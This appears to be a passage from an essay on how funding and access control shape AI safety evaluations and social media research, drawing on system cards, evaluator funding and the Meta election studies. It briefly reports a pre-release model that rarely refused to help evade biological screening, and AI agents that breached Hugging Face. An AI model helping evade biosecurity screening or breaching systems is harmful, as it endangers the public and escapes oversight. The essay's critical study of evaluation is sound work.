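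Whether market-aligned HCI research is a template for AI safety evaluation depends on what "market-aligned" means. In Gilbert's narrow sense, it mostly is not, because most safety tests are not attempts to enter health, games or another profitable sector. If the term means only that commercial interests steer the agenda, the question is still open. Answering it would require comparing the harms that developers test for with the harms they neglect, to see whether the neglected ones would cost more to fix. Counting tests related to profitable industries would be of little use.

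For the same reason, a lot of safety testing is not evidence against commercial influence. Gilbert's theory allows for plenty of research on harm if the remedies are cheap or help companies avoid regulation. Some testing may also protect a company from blame. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that a system card has to include a lot of material in case something goes wrong, even though that material looks exactly as one would expect.

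### An evaluation also informs a decision

A CHI paper contributes to its field, and usually no product launch depends on it. A safety evaluation can add to general knowledge too, but it also helps a company decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, so it can be useful even if nobody outside the company reads it.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case of this kind. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading biological screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had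 refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection and the others had covered it.

OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December. By then the company had fixed the problem, so the finding was partly good news. A count of published papers would include this evaluation as one short report but would not capture its main effect, a change to the product.

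The link to a decision also makes some numbers more sensitive than they would be in an academic paper. In its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. Mowshowitz reports that in early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for this kind of risk, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The difference between 1.9 and 2 would hardly matter in an academic estimate this uncertain, but it matters much more if the company treats a doubling as a warning sign.

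### Five predictions

If commercial interests shape safety evaluation as Gilbert thinks they shape CHI, several patterns should follow. The table lists each pattern with an observation that would count against it.

| | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation effort follows business value | Developers test heavily for harms that carry little legal, commercial or reputational risk for them |
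| 2 | Outside support goes to a few researchers whose approach suits developers | Developers support many groups, including persistent critics |
| 3 | Evaluations attribute harm to users or attackers more than to product design | Developers often test whether their own design choices cause harm, and report when they do |
| 4 | Developers publish unfavourable results less often than favourable ones | A complete record of tests shows similar publication rates for both |
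| 5 | The tests that developers choose rarely threaten revenue | Developers regularly run tests that could force them to delay, restrict or withdraw a profitable product |

The prediction about effort follows from the economics of externalities, and the developer interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* fit it. Developers gave low priority to disclosing information such as costs and the labour behind content moderation unless it helped with product adoption or legal compliance. The paper also found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. But these findings concern what companies disclose, and a company may test for more than it reports.

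Anthropic's 27 pages on model welfare are evidence against the prediction. They are almost twice as long as the cybersecurity chapter, and few customers seem likely to pay for them. The work may improve the company's reputation or help it recruit staff, but almost any test has some conceivable business value, so counting such benefits after the fact could make the prediction fit any result. A fair test of the prediction would have to measure business value in advance. For example, if a new law made developers pay for a certain harm, the prediction implies that they would test for it more. If testing stayed the same, that would be evidence against the prediction.

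Industrial selection happens when an industry favours honest researchers whose work already suits it. Prediction 2 extends this worry to evaluators. A few evaluators seem to appear repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, contributed tests to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and appears in Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. METR tested both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

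This is weak evidence of selection, because few organisations have the skills to test frontier models or the security to handle information about weapons. UK AISI also does not depend on company grants, whereas a university laboratory might. Comparing equally qualified groups that differ in how critical they are of developers would be more informative. If the critical groups received access just as often, that would be evidence against prediction 2.

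The third prediction is that companies will publish more about malicious users than about faults in their own products, because blocking a malicious user is often cheap, whereas changing a popular feature may reduce income. The simplest form of this prediction fits the Mythos 5.1 card poorly. The card's parts on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests, malicious agents and prompt injection take up about 48 pages, while the alignment chapter, which is largely about faults in the model itself, takes up 49.

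A narrower version of the theory might do better. It would predict that developers seldom test whether commercially useful features, such as a chatbot's warm personality or long memory, cause harm. A company may add these features deliberately because people like them, whereas a model's tendency to deceive is usually an unwanted fault. Developers do test some design choices. For example, Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds to the model on its own website, claude.ai, improved how it handled harmful requests. That result reflects well on the product, so evidence against the narrower prediction would have to come from tests that found fault with a profitable feature.

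Testing Prediction 4 requires more than a few examples of bad news. Developers do publish some. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, tested without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared. But an outsider would need both the published results and a list of the tests that the company ran or planned to calculate a publication rate. SecureBio's case also suggests that the prediction applies best to problems that remain in a product on sale, because a company loses little by disclosing a weakness it has already fixed.

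A company can publish a result but soften it through interpretation. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed to distinguish well between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but testing prediction 4 requires knowing whether Anthropic would have raised the same doubts about a reassuring score.

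The last prediction is the closest to Gilbert's example of misinformation research. Some AI tests clearly cost companies money. After testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in its cybersecurity filters, knowing that they would block some harmless customer requests. But there is also pressure to loosen filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. This could have been a sensible correction, a response to lost business, or both.

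A filter that inconveniences some biologists threatens fairly little revenue. A finding that a chatbot's personality makes lonely people more isolated could threaten much more, because the personality may be part of why people use the product. The best evidence against prediction 5 would be a developer that promised to withdraw a profitable feature if it failed a test, ran the test, and withdrew the feature when it failed.

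## How funding selects problems and researchers

Industrial selection can bias a field without anyone changing a result. If a company supports researchers whose usual methods tend to favour its products, their work will make up more of the published record.

### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs that doctors once prescribed for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks followed an irregular heartbeat, so it seemed plausible that suppressing the irregularity would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his research team tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured only whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

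Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on panels that advised the US drug regulator. Their measure gradually became the default, even among scientists without industry money. Morganroth had held the same views before the funding began. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and started more rigorous studies, and the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, so the selection had evidently not made them dishonest.

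A hypothetical example shows how the effect builds up. Half the researchers in a field use a sensitive method that finds harm in 80% of studies, and the other half use a less sensitive method that finds it in 20%. A company funds everyone who uses the less sensitive method, which doubles their output. New researchers learn their methods from existing researchers, in proportion to how much each group publishes, so more of them learn the less sensitive method.

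| Cohort | Researchers using the sensitive method | Studies using it | Studies that find harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the funding | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First funded cohort | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Second funded cohort | 33% | 20% | 32% |
| Third funded cohort | 20% | 11% | 27% |

After *n* funded cohorts, the share of studies that find harm is 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + 2^*n*), which falls towards 20% as *n* grows. If the company stopped paying after the third cohort, the share would stay at about 27%, because the next researchers would have learned their methods from a lopsided literature. Nobody in the example has committed misconduct. Either method could be more accurate, but the company chooses the one that suits its product.

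Holman and Bruner's own model is a computer simulation of 20 researchers who choose between giving patients a drug and withholding it. Withholding the drug succeeds 50% of the time, and giving it succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, every researcher tries the option that looks better to them between 50 and 100 times. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of colleagues in their network. The researchers use different methods, and some methods make the drug look more successful than others do. Occasionally a researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies a colleague's method. Colleagues who run many trials are the most likely to be copied.

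The simulated company funds anyone whose method makes the drug's success rate look at least a few percentage points higher than it is. The money pays for extra trials (20 or 100 a round in the main simulations) and does not change what the recipient believes. Even so, modest funding made the community less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and more funding made the problem worse. When everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to favour and so had no such influence.

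Holman and Bruner also use the model to test independent public funding as a remedy. A simulated agency funded any researcher who ran enough trials. If it counted company-funded trials, it mostly rewarded researchers the company had already chosen, and the community became less accurate. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded work when judging researchers, a rule that Holman and Bruner admit might be unpopular. Because the simulation uses assumed numbers, it shows that industrial selection can happen among honest people, but not that it has happened in any particular field.

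A company can select topics as well as methods. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes "industrial distraction", in which an industry supports sound research on other causes of a harm that its product contributes to. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing undesirable posts. Those studies may be correct and useful, but they examine what users do rather than how the platform's design affects what people see.

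### Industry ties in social media research

The most detailed measurements of such ties come from research on social media, not from CHI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals and searched public data for links between the 1,210 authors and four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. A link counted as a disclosable tie if the author had worked for a company, received its money or collaborated with its employees within the journal's disclosure period, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

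By this definition, 49% of the papers had a disclosable tie. A reader could have identified a tie in only 20% of them, even after checking the authors' affiliations, acknowledgements and funding statements. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The 49% includes papers with ties to companies other than funding. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding, and a tie to Google counted even if the paper was about Facebook. But the search probably missed a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors, they found that public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editors.

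Most authors had no ties to companies, and 21% had a disclosable one. The study measured support in company-years, each being one year of funding from, or collaboration with, one company. Authors averaged 1.27 company-years, and the highest total was 33. The top 10% of authors held 79% of all company-years. Some of this concentration arises because few authors had ties. If those authors had shared the support equally, the top 10% of all authors would still have held roughly half. The rest reflects long relationships between companies and a small group of academics.

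Authors with three or more papers in the collection were likely to have an industry tie, and those with six or more almost always did. This pattern would appear if company support helped researchers publish in the best journals. But companies may also seek out researchers who are already prominent, and people who write more papers have more co-authors and so more chances to acquire a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the ties or the prominence came first.

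Prominent researchers also judge other people's work. The study identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie. Editors with a sufficiently recent tie had handled about a third of these papers, and none of the published papers disclosed it. Of the papers that editors with industry ties handled, 11% were by the editor's recent co-authors, while the study found no such case among editors without ties.

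Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had agreed to let journals publish their names, and about 30% of those had recent ties. Assuming that anonymous reviewers have ties at the same rate, the study estimated that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with some link to companies. This figure is much less certain than the 49%, because reviewers who volunteer their names may differ from those who don't.

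The findings about topics come closest to Gilbert's argument. The study sorted the papers into five clusters by the earlier work they cited. The share of papers with industry ties was close to the overall rate for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. It was higher for misinformation sharing, which includes many experiments on why people pass on false headlines, and lower for platform dynamics, which covers how networks and platforms affect the spread of information. The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many papers as the platform cluster, but each paper received about half as many citations.

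This pattern fits Gilbert's example of misinformation research on Facebook. Studies of a platform's design are more likely to threaten its business than studies of what users share. But the pattern is a correlation in a small set of papers. Companies may have drawn scientists away from platform dynamics, or scientists who already preferred to study users may have found it easier to work with companies. Even in the second case, the companies could have shifted the field's focus without any scientist changing direction, as the drug manufacturers did.

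The papers also come from only seven broad scientific journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not know whether specialist venues look the same, so the 49% is not an estimate for CHI.

### Who pays for AI safety evaluations

AI developers have less need to find sympathetic professors because they run most of the tests they publish themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, traced the evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outsiders, or just over two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from a developer whose models they helped to evaluate.

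A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside evaluations. Funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders and evaluators had been paired at random. Random pairing is a weak baseline, since few funders take an interest in such a specialised field and they would tend to know the same few groups. The figures are also based on the number of evaluations rather than spending, so a quick automated test can count for as much as an experiment that took months.

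Developers pay for their internal tests and can also commission outsiders. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer agrees to one or pays for one. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the assessors credible partners but thought the arrangement fell well short of the promise.

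*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then published a list of four areas it wanted outside assessors to work on. OpenAI therefore chose the evaluators and also influenced their choice of problems, both of which a developer can do without making a grant.

Legislation is creating another source of income for evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with it, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). This guarantees some demand for audits, even from developers that don't want them. But developers still hire the auditors, so they may be able to choose among candidates with different approaches.

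#### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the closest equivalent to a company grant programme for professors. Its money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic partners such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the *AI Safety Fund* page of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that those four companies founded. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until it announced its closure in June 2025, and the Forum then took over.

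The developers' influence on the fund therefore seems to have grown. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six board members, all from the industry. They work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly in policy or public affairs. This does not mean that the board picks the winning proposals.

In its first round, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund gave money to researchers it had approached, and they could study only model versions that companies had already deployed. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 more recipients, who shared over $5 million. The fund chose them from more than 100 proposals submitted in response to calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. They included the evaluators Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI, as well as the University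 of Toronto, Morgan State University and the California Institute of Technology.

Judging by their titles, most of the projects concern attackers, biological threats or the behaviour of AI agents. No title mentions how a chatbot's design affects its ordinary users. The calls for proposals largely determined this before anyone applied. A researcher who wanted to study emotional dependence on chatbots would have had little reason to submit a proposal, so even a fair review could not have corrected the omission.

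#### Philanthropies and their links to developers

Philanthropic grants can be much larger than the whole AI Safety Fund. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists on its *Funders* page a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member group that makes evaluation results easier to compare. The two recipients do different work, but the gap suggests how much a field's priorities can depend on a few large donors.

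Philanthropies choose problems too. Coefficient Giving asked for better tests of what AI systems can do in its call for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*. Such a call can steer researchers just as a company's can, although the motive may be a donor's beliefs about catastrophic risk rather than product sales.

These donors have some ties to the industry. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Stan also reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. If Berger is right, some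 organisations that examine developers will have bigger budgets when those developers are worth more.

Coefficient Giving also has personal links to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article, points out that co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article estimates that Coefficient Giving recommends where about a third of AI safety funding goes. These links are a good reason for disclosure, but they are not evidence that Anthropic has influenced any particular grant.

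*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism of social media research to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman traces money from investors in AI companies to charities and from charities to evaluators, and shows that staff move between all three. For example, Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and a philanthropic funder. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental evaluator with similar links to BP and Shell.

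Bak-Coleman expects some readers to reply that donors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. Those facts would weaken the financial motive, but selection could still be a problem. People who have worked in the same few organisations may agree about which risks matter, and they may hire and fund others who agree with them. That could narrow the field even if none of them stood to gain financially.

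Some evaluators limit the money they accept. Beth Barnes of METR has written that the organization takes donations from individual employees of AI developers, except senior decision-makers, and that these donations must make up less than half of its funding. Barnes also says METR is not immune from conflicting incentives. Such a cap reduces the influence of any one donor but does not widen the range of people who want to fund this work.

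#### Government money

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models without relying on grants from developers. Brundage and colleagues count only a few such institutes and a few specialised private evaluators. Companies can also help fund public programmes. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million programme whose backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The programme funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, not safety evaluations, and its 60 projects range from mathematics to economics.

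Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and proposes that developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments. Pooling would make it harder for one developer to reward a favourite, but it would not necessarily remove industrial selection, since developers may share an interest in certain methods and topics. Holman and Bruner's simulation suggests that if the fund judged applicants by their past work for developers, it would tend to support those the developers had already selected.

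### Have developers selected their evaluators?

Prediction 2 was that outside support would go to a few researchers whose approach suits developers. The evidence supports the part about support going to a few researchers. The same evaluators appear repeatedly in system cards, and some receive more than one kind of support. Apollo Research won a grant from the AI Safety Fund and then signed an agreement with OpenAI. SecureBio won a grant and tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. FAR.AI, another grantee, says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it has raised more than $30 million from several funders.

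There is much less evidence that these groups' approach suits developers. SecureBio reported a weakness in one layer of OpenAI's protections, and METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic was close to the company's own warning level. Such results are awkward for a developer, but neither group is a persistent critic, which would be clearer evidence against the prediction. The shortage of qualified evaluators also remains a rival explanation.

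The prediction is half supported so far, and the AI Safety Fund could provide a better test. If it released its rejected proposals with the names removed, independent experts could rate proposals without knowing which ones had won funding. Industrial selection would be more likely if, among proposals of similar quality, those that examined product design had lost more often than those about attackers. It would be even stronger evidence if an evaluator lost support soon after adopting a method that produced worse results for developers, similar to Winkle's cancelled contracts.

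Developers can also favour certain work without paying for it. Leicht notes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they can boost findings through the access they give evaluators and what they feature in system cards. This attention may help a group attract staff and later grants. It resembles the extra output in Holman and Bruner's model, but funding records would not show it.

### Why grants matter less than in academic research

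A social media company has to find a professor who already prefers to work on a suitable topic, but an AI developer can assign one to its own staff.

Suppose, in the invented example, that industrial selection reduced the share of outside evaluations that find harm from 50% to 27%, and affected every outside evaluation. Outsiders ran only 32% of the evaluations in system cards, so the share of all evaluations that find harm would fall by about 7 percentage points. A developer's decision to use a less sensitive test could affect the other 68% immediately, without a new generation of researchers.

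This calculation weights all evaluations equally, though some matter more than others. Readers may trust an outside result more because the developer did not produce it, which would make the selection of outsiders matter more than the calculation indicates. Internal methods can also spread. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that evaluation on developers' terms can make a narrow, developer-centred purpose seem normal. If new evaluators learn from system cards, they may inherit developers' methods, much as newcomers in the simulation inherit those of the most productive researchers.

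Grants probably matter most for research on bias, privacy and other effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that developers' own reporting on these subjects is sparse and often superficial. Outsiders therefore do much of the work, and someone other than the developer usually has to pay for it. This makes it more like academic research on social media, where funders can gradually change what a field studies by choosing which researchers to support.

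## How control of access limits what outsiders can study

Social media companies and AI developers can limit research even by people with no industry funding or ties, because they control access to the data and models those researchers need. Social media companies hold the records of what people see and do on their platforms. AI developers hold their unreleased models and the records of how people use the released ones. The evidence on platforms in this section comes from social media research in general, not from CHI papers, but HCI researchers who study these platforms often need the same data.

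### How platforms withdrew their data

In the mid-2010s, most social media companies gave researchers extensive access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, companies cut back this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Boutopoulou (2026) describes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* how Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Meta offers a newer library of public posts, but researchers have to apply to use it.

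Researchers can also collect data without a company's permission, by scraping (copying public pages with software) or by asking users to share what they see. Both methods carry legal risks. Facebook threatened legal action against the NYU Ad Observatory, a university project that gathered data from users. Elon Musk's X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech.

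Companies also set conditions on the access they grant. API terms typically require researchers to delete any post that the company has removed. This protects privacy, but it also removes many of the worst posts from the data, so a study of the rest will underestimate how much harmful content was on the platform.

In the EU, by contrast, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, as Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X is also challenging a €120 million fine for breaking the EU's transparency rules, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In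 €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will support its case.

### Social Science One

Social Science One was an attempt to reconcile research with privacy. Facebook would supply aggregated data about the links people shared, philanthropic funders would pay for the research, and independent academics would carry it out. But by August 2019, the 83 scholars whose proposals had won funding could see only part of the promised data, and some could not complete their projects, according to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019). That December, the co-chairs and European advisers of Social Science One complained that Facebook had still supplied only a "light" dataset of very limited scientific value. The funders had begun to withdraw, and researchers waited almost two years in all for the data.

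The advisers also asked for independent auditors to check platform data, because otherwise every finding would depend on trusting the company. In September 2021 Facebook announced that the data it had given researchers accidentally left out users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Several teams had already published papers using the data.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, found that correcting Facebook's error lowered the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news from 10% to 7%. The corrected figure was still too high, because the dataset covered only links with at least 100 public shares, and fake news is more likely to reach that threshold. In a representative sample, the share was 2.5%. Poor data can therefore make a company look worse than it is, and nothing indicates that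 Facebook made the mistake on purpose.

### The 2020 election study

Meta gave outsiders much more access when it worked with academics to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts* reports that the founders of Social Science One recommended two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the academic side. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 colleagues. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that Meta had no authority to restrict the findings, whether or not they were favourable. Both sides recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

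Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for three years, including 350 online meetings. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but called its independence "independence by permission", and he did not regard the project as a model for others (interview in Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

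The academics had the final say on methods and interpretation, but they could not hold the raw data. Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. The academics could switch off parts of Facebook, but Meta refused to let them invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation.

The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candour. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully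 but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

Meta's researchers also recommended finishing first the papers they thought least likely to find large effects. There were ordinary reasons for this order, since those experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal, but it meant that the first headlines were good for Meta.

Those papers appeared in July 2023. In separate experiments, the team replaced Facebook's algorithmic feed with posts in reverse chronological order, removed reshared posts, and reduced content from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably reduced polarisation. Clegg wrote that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal, partly because no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the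 only cause. The academics' announcement, CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), emphasised that the algorithms greatly influenced what people saw, even though changing them did not sway political attitudes. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, reported that removing political advertisements for six weeks also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

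#### The 63 temporary measures

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It compared people who saw the newest posts first with a control group who kept Facebook's usual algorithm. During the experiment, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit misinformation around the election, so the control group no longer had the usual algorithm. The published paper did not report these measures.

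In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much this mattered. The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election.

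For example, suppose that 10% of the content in the chronological feed was untrustworthy. The algorithmic feed would then have contained 5.9%. If the emergency measures had already cut that share by 24%, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown about 7.8%, which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less. This calculation is rough because the fall began on 3 November, when the experiment was almost half over, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The public also does not know when most of the 63 measures started and ended.

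The academics replied that their conclusions were valid because they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had said so in the paper. Beckwith (2024) reports in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* that they accepted the changes might limit how far the results applied elsewhere. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The editor of *Science* thought no correction was necessary but published an editorial to alert readers.

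The academics' reply is fair as a defence of the experiment, but most readers wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month, and the paper gave them no way to tell that these months were unusual. Bagchi and colleagues could raise the problem only because they had the links dataset Facebook had released through Social Science One. When they wrote, Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022.

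### Why so much research is about users

Platform data mostly record what people share and click on. They contain much less about what people see, and almost nothing about how the algorithm chooses it. A researcher who depends on these data can easily study why someone shares a false headline, but will struggle to find out why the platform showed it to them.

Control of access is another possible explanation for the pattern in the previous section, where high-profile papers on misinformation sharing outnumbered those on platform dynamics. Companies could have produced much of that pattern by releasing data only about users, even if they did not favour researchers who blamed users.

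A more recent project has a similar limitation. In a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on its teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask which content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feed for teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories might discover that heavy users feel worse, but they could not find out whether such posts were responsible. The restriction has an obvious privacy rationale, since a list of what a troubled teenager has viewed is very sensitive.

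### Levels of access to an AI model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to AI models into three broad levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about what happens inside the model, or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and change all of the model's internal workings. The table below breaks these levels down further and adds the records of real use.

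| What the researcher can use | Who usually has it | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Anyone | How does the finished product respond to a request? |
| API for a released model | Anyone who opens an account | Does a behaviour persist over thousands of automated tests? |
| Pre-release version | Evaluators the developer chooses | Is there a danger that the developer could fix before launch? |
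| Version without safeguards | A few chosen evaluators | What could a person do with the model if the safeguards failed? |
| Written reasoning | Some chosen evaluators | Did the model fail a task, or did it refuse or hold back? |
| Internal workings and weights | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public | Does the model have abilities or tendencies that ordinary questions miss? |
| Records of real use | The developer | How often does harm occur, and to whom? |

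(Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

Deeper access can make rare dangers much easier to detect. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 500). If the developer reveals the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, the evaluator may be able to read the probability of the harmful answer directly.

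Some developers have granted parts of this deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used full white-box access to study a closed model. Researchers have instead tested white-box methods on models with public weights, and the results may not carry over to the leading closed models.

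### Outsiders can test the product but not observe its use

Outsiders can test a released chatbot and publish the results without asking the developer, which helps to explain why they produce most post-release evaluations. For example, a researcher who suspects that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English can write pairs of questions that differ only in the quality of the English and send each question hundreds of times. Social media research has no close equivalent. An experiment on Facebook's feed requires control over what an algorithm shows to real people, so the academics needed Meta's permission in 2020.

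In such tests, safeguards may hide what the model could do without them, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, also point out that a developer could give evaluators one version of a model and sell another. They suggest giving every version a unique identifier, which need not reveal anything about how the model works.

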